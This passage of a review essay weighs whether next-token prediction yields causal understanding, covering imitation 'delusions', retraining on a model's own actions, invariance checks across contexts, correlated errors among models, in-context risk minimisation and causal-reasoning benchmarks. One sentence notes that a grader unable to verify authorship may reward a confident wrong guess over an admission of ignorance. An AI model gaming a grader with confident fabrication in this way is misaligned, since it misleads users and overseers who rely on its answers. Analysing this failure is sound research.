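The expert's choice was evidence about where the prize was because the prize's position had caused that choice, whereas it had not caused the model's choice. The prize plays the same role here as the weather does in the ice cream example.

The error can build up over repeated choices. In another example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the records knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. Its probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 0.20 to 0.08. If it counts its own choice as though the expert had made it, the probability rises to 0.33, because the choice multiplies the odds by six and the loss only divides them by three.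 Ortega and colleagues ran three simulations of this mistake, each with twenty plays, and in two of them the model got stuck on a bad machine. When the model instead treated its past choices as interventions, it came to favour the best machine in all three runs.

The same thing can happen in text whenever the writers knew something they left out. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) imagine a language model that has to name the author of a research paper without enough information and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so a name in the training data is good evidence of who wrote the paper. The model therefore continues as if Maxwell were the author. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be small when the conversation makes the hidden facts clear, and serious when the conversation is ambiguous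 and the model cannot get more information.

A larger model would make the same mistake, because the model in the box example already predicts its training data as well as possible. Labels marking the model's own words would not be enough either if the labelled replies in the training data came from people who knew the answers.

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching. After the model acts, an expert reveals what they would have done instead. Training makes the expert's action more probable, while the episode continues from the model's action. This requires an expert to be present throughout. Recordings cannot replace the expert, because once the model departs from a recording, nothing shows what the expert would have done next. Another recording might begin with the model's choice, but the hidden facts behind it may have been different. Lampinen and colleagues'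 network avoided the problem because its expert acted on experimental results that were in the record.

Hidden causes can severely impair a system that learns by imitation. In the simulated control tasks of *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), the success rate of every ordinary imitation method fell to near zero when the distribution of the hidden causes changed after training. Versions that adjusted for the causal structure kept much more of their performance, but one of them never succeeded in the hardest mazes.

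### Training on the model's own actions

The remaining reply is to deny the first premise. Developers can go beyond a fixed data set by letting the model act and then training it on the results. Douglas and colleagues tried this with a small network that had learned from experts how to open a padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings stayed the same in every game for ten of the switches but changed from game to game for the other five, and only the experts knew those five settings. The network learned to predict that the lock would open once it had set those last five switches, as the lock always had for the experts.

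The researchers then trained the network on its own games, with its failures labelled as failures. A measure of how far its expectation of success was from the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but its rate of finding the right code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. The extra training removed most of the delusion but could not supply the facts that only the experts had known.

A predictor can also be wrong about its own future choices. Douglas and colleagues describe a card game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, opening with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners opened with a heart, because most of those who opened with a diamond later chose a heart and lost. A model that imitates winners will therefore open with a heart two thirds of the time, even though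 it would always win if it opened with a diamond. If the model then trains repeatedly on its own wins, its odds of opening with a diamond double each time, from 1:2 to 1:1 to 2:1.

Douglas and colleagues prove that this kind of repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy in finite games, provided the model starts with some chance of making every move. In a test on noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised the model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first. Their measure of the mismatch between the model's winning play and its ordinary predictions did not fall, but the theory guarantees a fall only in the limit.

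The 2022 argument treated fine-tuning as the most important and least certain point in the dispute. Its first objection was that continued training would only replace the old shortcuts with those of the new environment. This is a good objection if the new training is again ERM on what other people did. It has much less force if the model's own actions produce the data. For example, a seller who hands out shorts at random and counts the sales has broken the link between shorts and weather. The second objection is harder to answer. A model's actions may change its situation faster than retraining can follow, and in the real world a disaster could come before the correction.

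Today's agents usually go through reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. The premise that training uses only a fixed data set therefore does not hold for them. The account of delusions also does not fully apply to the tasks they train on, because the model chose the actions there itself. An agent trained this way on the slot machines would learn to leave a machine that keeps losing, because staying earns less reward.

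The other premises still hold. Tasks have hidden causes, these can differ between training and use, and people use the models to act. Delusions can also persist where scoring does not detect them. If a grader cannot check who wrote the research paper, a confident "Maxwell" may score at least as well as an admission of ignorance. *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* uses the argument to suggest that laboratories may have been scaling the wrong thing, since a model that interacts with the world has to predict what follows from do(action).

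Training on interventions can improve causal reasoning when the right answers are available. In *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026), a model answered questions about interventions and counterfactuals in simulated systems, where every answer could be checked, and then trained on the answers it got right. Its accuracy rose with the number of questions, and with that number fixed at 64,800, it learned best when the systems became gradually more complex. It is rarely possible to check every answer outside a simulator.

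Being able to intervene may not be enough without such training. *CausalGame* (2026) places agents built on leading language models in games with hidden common causes, biased samples and measurement errors. Although the agents could interact with the game, all of them remained well below the best achievable survival rate of about 82%. Giving them more computation for reasoning changed the results by less than one percentage point. The 0.3% of runs that reached the optimum scored zero on causal reasoning, so those agents had succeeded by trial and error. This is consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorem, under which an agent needs causal knowledge to succeed across many shifts but not in a single game. *CausalGame* measures existing models, and how much they would improve with reinforcement learning inside such games is still unknown.

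## The case for judging answers by what stays the same across contexts

The first two positions concern what a model has to learn about causes. Lopez-Paz asks how to tell a true answer from one that is merely probable, and takes an idea of truth from philosophy. The proposal leaves next-token training unchanged and checks each answer afterwards by asking the same question in several contexts and keeping only what the answers share.

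### Objectivity as invariance

In *Invariances* (2001), the philosopher Robert Nozick called a fact objective if it stays the same under all admissible transformations, meaning the relevant changes of viewpoint, instrument or description. Water freezes at 0 or 32 depending on the temperature scale, so neither number is an objective fact about water.

Nozick's main example comes from special relativity. Suppose one observer finds that two events are 5 seconds and 3 light-seconds apart. A second observer, moving at 60% of the speed of light, sees both events happen in the same place, 4 seconds apart. The observers disagree about the time and the distance, but both get 16 when they subtract the square of the distance from the square of the time. Nozick considers this combined interval objective, but not the separate times and distances. He thought invariance explains three familiar marks of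 an objective fact: people can reach it from different angles, they can agree about it, and it does not depend on what anyone believes or wants.

In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, the philosopher James Woodward (2000) calls a relation between two variables causal if it is invariant, meaning that it continues to hold under at least some interventions on them. Barometer readings fall before storms because low air pressure causes both. If someone sets the dial at random and fixes it there, the link with storms disappears. By contrast, the relation between the temperature and pressure of a gas in a rigid container is causal, because heating the gas raises its pressure as the gas law predicts.

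Woodward requires stability under interventions because every relation is stable under some changes. All the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on one day in 1999 might have been dimes, and this would still have been true if Mars had moved or China had changed its leader. But a penny put into the pocket would not have become a dime. Invariance also comes in degrees, since a relation can hold under some interventions and not others. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward therefore called a claim of invariance incomplete until it specifies the changes under which the relation holds.

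Nozick's test and Woodward's can give different results. "Barometers fall before storms" is true from every viewpoint, but it does not describe a cause. Asking a model the same question from many viewpoints can at best separate true statements from false ones. Learning about causes this way requires asking directly what would happen if someone moved the barometer's dial.

### Probable and false

Lopez-Paz argues that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. Improbable things happen every day, as when someone wins the lottery, and a lie becomes probable if it appears often enough in the training text.

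Lopez-Paz's example is the sentence "The capital of France is Berlin". Suppose the largest source in the training text repeats it 900 times, while ten other sources each name Paris ten times. Next-token training on the pooled text gives Berlin a probability of 0.9. This matches Berlin's frequency in the text, but ten of the eleven sources name Paris. A person who heard Berlin from one source and Paris from the radio, friends, teachers and encyclopaedias would dismiss Berlin as an error or propaganda.

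The lottery argument is the weaker of the two, because someone who gave the winning ticket a chance of one in ten million before the draw made no mistake. The Berlin argument is better, because training estimates only the probability that a sentence appears in text, which differs from the probability that it is true.

The training loss is also an imperfect guide to how often a model is right. On a yes-or-no question, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 has a loss of 0.67, and one that gives it 0.49 has a loss of 0.71. The first is right and the second wrong, but their losses are almost the same. A confident mistake costs 4.6. Over ten questions, this can rank two models in the wrong order:

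| Model | Questions right | Probability given to the right answer | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 5 of 10 | 0.51 when right, 0.49 when wrong | 0.69 |
| Confident | 8 of 10 | 0.99 when right, 0.01 when wrong | 0.93 |

The confident model would have to be right about 85% of the time to match the hesitant one's loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) derives this break-even accuracy for any starting point, and it is sometimes lower than the original accuracy. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time with a confidence of 0.6 can reduce its loss by raising its confidence to 0.8, even if its accuracy drops to 77%.

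They also prove a theorem about copying long strings of zeros and ones. It covers most commonly used Transformers, the standard type of network for language models. Suppose such a model correctly copies every opening stretch of some endless string, with a confidence of at least 0.99 in each bit. Then, at every sufficiently long length, there is another string that the model copies wrongly, although its average loss per token is at most a tiny margin above 0.01. This happens because changing one bit of a very long input barely changes the model's output, so the model writes out the original string. One mistake in a long string adds little to the average loss. For example, 999 tokens with a loss of 0.01 and one with a loss of 4.6 average less than 0.015. The researchers saw the same trend in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, when they compared a string of zeros with one that ended in a 1.

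In a further experiment, the researchers trained a network to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. The training strings had up to 16 bits, and the researchers saved a copy of the network every 100 steps. On new strings of familiar lengths, copies with lower loss tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between loss and accuracy. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest losses.

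So a developer who chooses between models by their loss may choose badly after a distribution shift. That does not show that choosing by invariance would work better, and Veličković and colleagues offer no replacement for cases where nobody can measure accuracy. It is also useful that the loss penalises confident mistakes, because a model that assigns 99% probability to every answer but is wrong a fifth of the time is dangerous to rely on, and its accuracy alone does not show that it is overconfident.

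### The proposed procedure

Lopez-Paz accepts next-token training as a way to acquire fluency and broad knowledge, and assumes that the training text contains many clues about stable relations. The proposed procedure uses the trained model to look for them:

1. The model receives a question, such as what is wrong with a patient who has certain symptoms.
2. It lists perspectives or irrelevant factors that could change the answer. For the patient, these might be the viewpoints of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist.
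3. It answers the question separately from each viewpoint and writes out its reasoning if it can.
4. It reads all the answers together with a prompt such as "What is invariant across the following answers?" and returns their common core. If there is none, it should abstain.
5. Developers can then fine-tune the model on the question and the common core, so that it later gives this answer directly.

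Self-consistency, or majority voting, samples a model repeatedly in the same context and takes the most frequent answer. If the model answers "lupus" 70% of the time, drawing more samples makes lupus more certain to win, whether or not the patient has it. Suppose instead that one of the three specialists suspects lupus, another lymphoma and the third thyroid disease, but all want a blood count. A vote on the diagnosis has no winner, but the extraction step returns the blood count. The common core can therefore be an answer the model would be unlikely to give in any single context.

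Lopez-Paz also expects written reasoning to help. A classifier labels a photograph "waterbird" without giving a reason, while a language model might write that it can see water but doesn't recognise the bird, which would reveal a shortcut. When two answers conflict, the model can look for the step where their reasoning diverged. Lopez-Paz adds that this requires the written reasoning to reflect how the model reached its answer. These richer outputs are the main reason to hope that the procedure will succeed where IRM showed only limited evidence of an advantage over ERM.

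Lopez-Paz only sketches the procedure and reports no experiments on it. One weakness is that the same model generates the contexts, answers in them and identifies what the answers have in common, all by the next-token prediction that the procedure is supposed to check.

### Experiments on related methods

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More*, had already tested a similar method. Two agents built on the same model propose and criticise up to five "aspects" of a question. For the question of who invented the light bulb, these might include official filings or patent disputes. The model then reasons and answers several times under each aspect. The method converts the best answer for each aspect into a vector, and abstains if the vectors point in very different directions or cluster around "I don't know". Otherwise it merges the answers, giving more weight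 to the aspects it rates as more reliable.

One example is the question "Who is the bell ringer of Notre Dame?" Three commercial models answered "Quasimodo", a character in a novel. The same models gave other answers when the researchers asked them to consider written records.

The table shows overall accuracy with GPT-4.1, counting an abstention as correct when the question had no definite answer:

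| Test | Majority vote | Method without aspects | Reasoning pooled across aspects | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 87.1% | 86.9% | 83.5% | 91.4% |
| KUQ (known unknowns) | 74.6% | 73.3% | 73.9% | 76.8% |
| AVeriTeC (fact-checking) | 62.0% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| AbstainQA (academic subjects) | 68.2% | 67.6% | 62.0% | 69.6% |

The comparison with majority voting overstates the full method's advantage, because the voting had no abstention rule. The pooled column gives better evidence. The pooled version uses the same aspects but mixes their reasoning together, and it scores lower on every test. This supports keeping contexts separate, because mixing them loses information, as pooling environments does in ERM.

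But the gains are small outside TruthfulQA. On AVeriTeC, the full method still failed to abstain on about 61% of claims with missing or conflicting evidence. Nguyen and colleagues found that its most common errors came from spurious facts, which they attribute to the limits of the model's own knowledge. The experiments also test abstention more directly than they test the extraction of a common core.

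*Second Guess* (2026) describes a much simpler related method for multiple-choice questions. The method repeats each question with "I don't know" as an extra option, and abstains if the model changes its answer in any way.

### Errors that all the contexts share

Lopez-Paz concedes that contexts produced by one model are not independent sources. They can reveal the effects of framing but not errors found throughout the training corpus. To detect those errors, Lopez-Paz suggests using contexts from other models, retrieved documents or experiments.

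Polling different models helps more than sampling one model repeatedly. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) found that errors had a correlation of 0.68 between repeated samples from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a vote over 32 samples from one model got 43% right, while a vote among four different models got 70%. Some of that difference could come from better models on the panel, but a panel of distinct models still scored 12 to 17 percentage points higher when Liu matched the accuracy of its members.

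A correlation of 0.47 is still high. In Liu's model of shared errors, if each of M models is right with probability a and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that all of them are wrong is

∏ ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), for j = 0 to M − 1, with k = 1/ρ − 1

For four models that are each right 60% of the time, this gives an 18% chance that all four are wrong if their errors have a correlation of 0.47, and a 26% chance if the correlation is 0.68. If the errors were independent, the chance would be 2.6%.

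When all the models are wrong, they may still give different answers, and the procedure would then abstain. How often they agree on a wrong answer depends on the subject. When four models were unanimous on a set of competition mathematics problems, they were right 99.5% of the time, but unanimous answers to graduate-level science questions were right only 77% of the time. Some of the shared mistakes came from conventions, such as giving a quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use.

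Shared errors were even more common in a test of legal knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on average, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Better models may not solve this problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong.

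The Berlin example works only because the lie is in one source. The same test would accept a myth repeated by teachers, newspapers and encyclopaedias, and reject a discovery reported by a single laboratory. Retrieval can bring back the same myth. Of the remedies Lopez-Paz lists, only experiments are sure to provide evidence from outside the existing text.

### Which changes count

Judging an answer by what stays the same requires choosing which transformations are admissible, and the question does not specify them. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level and at about 90 °C at an altitude of 3,000 metres. If changing the altitude is admissible, no single number is correct in both places, and the model should abstain. Reframing the question is better, following what Lopez-Paz calls the invariance principle: "Frame your question so its answer matches across situations." Specifying the air pressure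 makes one answer hold everywhere, as specifying the newspaper's location did for local news. But this requires already knowing that the boiling point depends on air pressure and not on the language of the question.

Nozick agreed that the admissible transformations cannot be known a priori, and proposed that science discovers them together with the facts. People start from the invariances that evolution shaped them to notice. When new facts don't fit, scientists revise the theory, its mathematics, the list of transformations or the list of objective things, until all four fit together again. In relativity, this process removed length from the list of objective things and added the space-time interval.

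Lopez-Paz suggests that a language model could do something similar, where its answers suggest new contexts and those contexts produce new answers. In physics, however, the disruptions came from measurements. A model that adjusts its contexts only to its own answers could settle on beliefs that are consistent but false.

The philosopher Colin McGinn, reviewing Nozick's book in The New York Review of Books, rejected its definition of objectivity as invariance. Length depends on the observer's motion, but it doesn't depend on anyone's mind, and anyone can measure it, so it is objective by Nozick's own three marks. Turning a bottle leaves its colour unchanged, and painting it leaves its position unchanged, but neither fact shows which property is more objective. These examples seem to refute the definition. They are less of a problem for the procedure, which needs only that true answers survive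 changes of context more often than false ones. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer will depend on the contexts.

People's values influence which contexts they consider. The Brains Blog's *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* describes research in which people were more likely to think of a possibility if they considered it good, even when they thought it was no more frequent. A model that learned from human writing may overlook unwelcome contexts in the same way. Models also differ in the contexts they use. When Nguyen and colleagues compared the aspects that GPT-4.1 and a Llama model had used to reach correct answers, the topics overlapped by more than 70% on only 46% of the TruthfulQA questions and 18% of the AVeriTeC claims. Different sets of contexts can evidently lead to the same right answer, so there may be no single correct set.

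Using more contexts also makes a true answer more likely to be lost. If a true answer has a 95% chance of surviving each context, independently of the others, its chance of surviving all of them is 77% with five contexts, 36% with twenty and 8% with fifty. Adding contexts does not remove a myth that the model repeats in every one. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that too many contexts can leave an empty answer, and relates this to what Nozick called a trade-off between breadth and depth, but gives no rule for when to stop adding them.

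Some answers should vary with the context. "Quasimodo" is the right answer to a question about the novel, so a reply that separates the novel from the historical record is more useful than declining to answer. Answers to moral and political questions may have nothing in common across contexts. For these, Lopez-Paz points to a different method, consulting simulated people and preserving their disagreements.

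The main objection Lopez-Paz considers is that enough data would cover every correlation in every environment, so a model trained on it would need no principle of invariance. Lopez-Paz replies that new environments keep arising, so people will always use models partly outside their training data. This is a good reason to expect some errors to remain, but it does not show that looking for a common core would correct them better than more varied data or a more informative context would.

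## The case that scale, varied data and context are enough

On this view, a good enough text predictor already has what the other positions say it lacks. In next-token training, the model with the lowest loss is the one that assigns the right probability to each token given all the text before it. If that text reveals the situation, the right probability is the one for that situation. A large and varied corpus also contains cases in which each shortcut fails, so a model trained on it can learn when to rely on the shortcut. Lowering the loss would then already reward anything that a separate principle of causation or invariance could add.

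The three-variable system, in which X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, shows how this could work. Suppose some of the training data come from the ordinary environment with e² = 9, and the rest from one where the link from Y to X2 has the opposite sign. Linear regression on the pooled examples, with and without knowledge of the environment, has these average squared errors:

| Training data | Error in the ordinary environment | Error with X2 reversed |
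|---|---|---|
| 10% reversed, environment unknown | 2.3 | 30.4 |
| 50% reversed, environment unknown | 9 | 9 |
| Either mixture, environment known | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With an even mixture of the two environments, ERM drops X2 and learns the rule that uses only the cause, even though it is given no causal information. Context reduces the error further, because the environment can be inferred from how often X1 and X2 share a sign in a run of unlabelled examples. Twenty examples are enough to identify it more than 99.9% of the time. A model that has learned the rule for each environment can then apply the right one and reach an error of 0.90 in either.

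### Training on one environment at a time

Gupta and colleagues turn this idea into a method called in-context risk minimisation (ICRM):

1. Pick one training environment at random, such as one writer in a collection of handwriting.
2. Draw a number of examples from it and arrange them in a sequence.
3. Train a network to predict each example's label from its input and all the earlier inputs in the sequence, but not their labels.
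4. After training, let inputs from a new environment arrive one at a time, and use those that have already arrived as context. The weights stay fixed.

ICRM is still ERM, since the network minimises an average error, but the input is larger. The environment labels are used only to group the examples. Most text is already grouped, because a document usually has one author and one setting, so ordinary next-token training resembles ICRM more than training on shuffled images does.

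Gupta and colleagues prove four results about the ideal ICRM predictor. With no context, it matches the pooled ERM predictor on the kinds of input that the training data cover. With ever longer context from a training environment, its uncertainty about the label falls to what it would be if the environment were known:

H(Y | X, C) → H(Y | X, E)

Here H measures average uncertainty, X is the current input, C is the context and E is the environment. The proof assumes that some function of the context converges to the features of the environment that matter for the prediction. Under further conditions, mainly that the inputs differ statistically between environments, even one earlier input lowers the expected loss, and each additional one lowers it more.

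The fourth result covers new environments. It assumes that the inputs for each of two labels form a bell-shaped cluster whose position and spread vary with the environment. Suppose a blood test gives readings around 2 for healthy patients and around 4 for sick ones at the training hospital. A new hospital uses a different machine, and its unlabelled readings cluster around 3 and 5. A long context reveals the two clusters but not which one contains the sick patients. The algorithm in the proof copies the labelling of the closest training environment, so it labels the cluster around 5 as sick.

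Readings at the new hospital can be very different from those at the old one without causing trouble. Clusters at 102 and 104 would be fine, because the higher reading still means illness. But if the new machine reports an inverted scale, with sick patients at 3 and healthy ones at 5, the algorithm gets nearly everyone wrong. With equal numbers of sick and healthy patients and a standard deviation of 0.5 in each cluster, its accuracy is about 2%, where 98% was possible.

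More varied training data can fix this. Suppose a second training hospital has an inverted scale, with healthy patients at 14 and sick ones at 12. The algorithm will then also treat a new hospital's clusters at 13 and 11 as inverted, because they are close to the second hospital's. The guarantee holds for any environment that is closer to some training environment than to any training environment with its labels swapped. The guarantee is that a suitable algorithm exists, but a trained network may not find it.

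### What happened on images

Gupta and colleagues tested ICRM on four image collections. In three of them, the test environments were absent from the training data, while Rotated MNIST used new digits at the same angles as in training. They also trained a version on sequences that mixed examples from all the environments. The table gives average accuracy:

| Dataset (what varies between environments) | ERM | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 100 earlier inputs | Mixed sequences, 100 earlier inputs |
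|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, handwritten characters (writer) | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.8% | 80.9% |
| Rotated MNIST, digits (angle) | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.2% | 92.7% |
| Camelyon17, tumour detection (hospital) | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.8% | 90.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C, objects (image distortion) | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 39.3% |

The results on the first two datasets fit the theory well. Without context, ICRM is about as accurate as ERM. It improves when its context includes other characters by the same writer or at the same angle, but loses most or all of that advantage when training mixes the environments. On the hardest test writer, accuracy rises from 59.0% with ERM to 70.6% with ICRM.

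Adapting to the test environment explains little of the gains on the other two datasets. On Camelyon17, ICRM beats ERM by 23 percentage points with no context, and giving it a hundred earlier images slightly lowers its score. Grouping the training examples by hospital makes no difference. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context produces better image features. The network's design does not explain the gain, because the same design trained without context scored only 50.1%. But ERM's score on this dataset varied widely between runs, and there was only one test hospital. The best evidence that context can stand in for an environment label therefore comes from the handwriting and rotated-digit datasets.

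### Why this is adaptation, and when it fails

Gupta and colleagues argue that ICRM can also uncover an invariant relation that ordinary ERM misses. House prices can illustrate their algebraic example. Suppose the price of a house equals its size plus the average income in its neighbourhood, plus noise, in suitable units. The data record each house's size and its owner's income. Within a neighbourhood, size and income each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5. Average income has a variance of 3 across neighbourhoods, while average size is the same everywhere.

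Regression on the pooled data gives 0.6·size + 0.8·income. This rule uses the owner's income as a stand-in for the neighbourhood's average income, and it underestimates the effect of size because richer owners have larger houses. A model given data on other houses in the neighbourhood can infer the average income and learn the true rule, in which size has a coefficient of 1 and the owner's income has a coefficient of 0. In a city where house sizes vary more, only the pooled rule's error grows.

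This is one fixed rule only if the neighbourhood's average income counts as an input. If only the features of the house count, the model's predictions for identical houses still change from place to place, so it adapts and is not an invariant predictor in the sense of IRM. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that gaining invariance by adding inputs makes each environment narrower. In the extreme case, an environment contains a single smoker, and some rule about smoking and cancer always holds there.

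Adaptation fails when the context does not distinguish between environments that need different rules. In the three-variable system, unlabelled inputs cannot show which of the two links has reversed. If both reversals are equally likely, a model can do no better than predict 0 every time, which gives an error of 18 however many inputs it sees. A sentence stating which link had reversed would reduce the error to 0.90. Unlike ICRM, language models can use such a sentence, but somebody has to know what changed and write it down.

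In an environment unlike any in training, a model can do worse because it adapts confidently in the wrong direction, as the inverted blood test showed. Gupta and colleagues also warn that a model that adapts to its context may adopt a harmful spurious correlation because the correlation predicts well in that context.

### Causal knowledge in text

The causal hierarchy theorem also challenges the scaling view, because it shows that observations alone almost never settle what interventions would do. Supporters of scaling reply that text contains much more than observations. Pearl accepted part of this reply in an interview with Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*. He said that he had not considered that training text could itself contain causal information, and that the hierarchy's restrictions no longer held because "text may contain information on levels two and three".

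A puzzle from a book by Pearl and Mackenzie prompted the concession. A captain signals to two riflemen, both fire, and the prisoner dies. Would the prisoner have lived if the first rifleman had not fired? After some prompting, ChatGPT explained that the second rifleman's shot would still have killed him. Pearl nevertheless maintained that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own, and predicted that it would need the same prompting for a problem with the same structure about inoculations.

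*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) gives this a formal basis. One of its examples is the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its Nobel prizes, which the paper attributes to national wealth. In a simple version, half of all countries are rich. Each rich country has a one-half chance of eating a lot of chocolate and, independently, a one-half chance of having many prizes. Poor countries do neither. Among countries that eat a lot of chocolate, half have many prizes. If an intervention made every country eat a lot of chocolate, only a quarter of all countries would have many prizes, the same share as without the intervention.

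Data on chocolate consumption and Nobel prizes cannot show that wealth causes both, but a text can state it. A model trained on such texts learns to predict the causal fact like any other pattern. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the answer was in its training data and repeating it lowered the training error. They call a model that answers this way a "causal parrot".

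Zečević and colleagues tested recall and simple reasoning. They did not test the conjecture itself because they considered it close to impossible to trace each answer to its source. On 20 questions about chains such as "A causes B and B causes C", GPT-3 got 45% right and two other models got 50% and 20%. GPT-4 later got them all right, though the researchers note that the questions may have been in its training data. Worked examples in the prompt also raised the older models' scores, but two of those models gained mainly by answering "yes" or "no" to everything, and always answering "yes" was enough to score 75%. When the researchers asked the models to reconstruct known causal graphs, GPT-3's answers changed markedly with the wording, and GPT-4 did no better overall.

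In their conjecture, Zečević and colleagues concede a good deal to the scaling view. They count a model as causal with respect to a question if it supplies the right interventional fact, wherever that fact came from. For questions that people have already answered in print, a model that reliably repeats the answers would be enough, but the disagreement still matters for new questions.

Lampinen and colleagues provide the best early evidence on those. Their network used a causal link that had never occurred in training, which contradicts the strict version of the conjecture, at least for small systems in which the learner can run its own experiments. In another test with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The network learned to experiment on exactly those five, even in combinations it had never seen.

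They also showed that explanations can determine which feature a network uses when the training data do not. In one set of training tasks, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so success did not reveal which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture, when no single object was unique in all three features. Text contains many such explanations, but the networks followed whichever explanation they were given, so a false one would presumably have misled them just as consistently.

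*At 87 Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a related objection to Pearl's remark that ChatGPT lacks a causal model. The argument is that text records what people knew, what they did and what happened next, and that a strong enough learner can pick up causation from these records without any special mechanism for it.

### Later tests of causal reasoning

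Newer models do well on many written tests. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports very good results for advanced models on causal reasoning. It also describes early GPT models that inferred causes where there were none and Qwen models that refused to infer causes the text supported, and adds that multiple-choice tests may let models succeed through shortcuts. *METER* (2026) found that irrelevant context easily distracted models when identifying causes, and that they often departed from the text on harder questions. These findings are a problem for the view that models can rely on context to identify the situation.

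*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found that models did no better on passages from their training data than on passages they had not seen. This counts against the view that models simply recite, since recitation should give them an advantage on the training passages. It also counts against the idea that exposure to text is enough. The results cannot show whether the models failed to learn the causal relations or failed to recall them.

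In a later interview, The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, Pearl argued that language models do not break the rules of the hierarchy, because they summarise models of the world that people have already built. He proposed a stricter test, which would give language models raw data and a chance to run experiments. He doubted that they could act as automated scientists without the articles on the internet.

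*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) came close to this test. An agent had to repair a simulated system with about 25 controls, such as a failing greenhouse or data centre, and could run at most 15 experiments. The researchers assigned each control's causal role at random, so the agent could not rely on what it had read about greenhouses. The agent passed only if its repair worked and its account of the cause was right.

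GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in fewer than 4%, although it got 96% right on a companion test that named the causal relation to examine. It evidently struggled to decide what to investigate. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems that had two independent causes.

These scores refute the claim that language models can only recite causal facts, because there were no facts to recite. But they don't show much causal insight, since a short script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them found a working repair in 51% of cases, against 53% for GPT-6 Astra. The script was poor at explaining the cause, however. Some of the agents' failures were due to limited memory. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra its whole history instead of only its own notes, its pass rate rose from 41% to 56%, which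 is the kind of improvement the scaling view would predict.

### New proofs and open-ended work

In November 2026 an AI research system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how far quantum computers can outperform classical ones. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, reports that the proof checker Lean has verified the proof and that human experts have worked through and understood it. No training text contained this proof, so the system went beyond recorded results.

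Mathematics is also an unusually favourable domain for such reach, because the rules of proof are the same in every environment and a checker can reject mistakes. If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts will include at least one success about 99% of the time, and the checker can identify it. Without a checker, choosing an attempt at random still succeeds only 1% of the time. Checkable answers also allow a model to train on its own successes by reinforcement learning. Achievements in mathematics are therefore better evidence for scale combined with checking than for plain ERM on text.

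Models do less well on open-ended work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard for employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and had trouble picking out the key findings. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but Astra scored 17 percentage points lower on these unfamiliar tasks.

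In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones, though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. The gap could arise because models lack a stable understanding of what matters in a new situation. A shortage of training signals for open-ended work would explain it equally well, and more data and better grading could remedy that shortage. Neither Epoch's results nor the proofs can show which explanation is right.

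### Environments that did not exist before

The main reply to the scaling view is that no collection of data covers every environment. Lopez-Paz gives the example of a network that has learned to add three-digit binary numbers. There are only 64 such sums, so a memorised table gives a perfect training score. With four digits there are 256 sums, and the table lacks 192 of them. Training on four-digit numbers would fill that gap, but the same problem would arise with five digits. More data of the same kind may even entrench a bias, because the loss favours interpolating between known cases and hardly constrains what the model does beyond them.

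Defenders of scale can answer that new situations are mostly new combinations of familiar parts. For a network trained on addition at many lengths, the carrying rule may be simpler to learn than an ever larger table of sums, and the blood test showed that adaptation can work far from the training data. This argument is plausible when the old relations still hold, but less so when they are reversed, and people's use of the models can cause such reversals.

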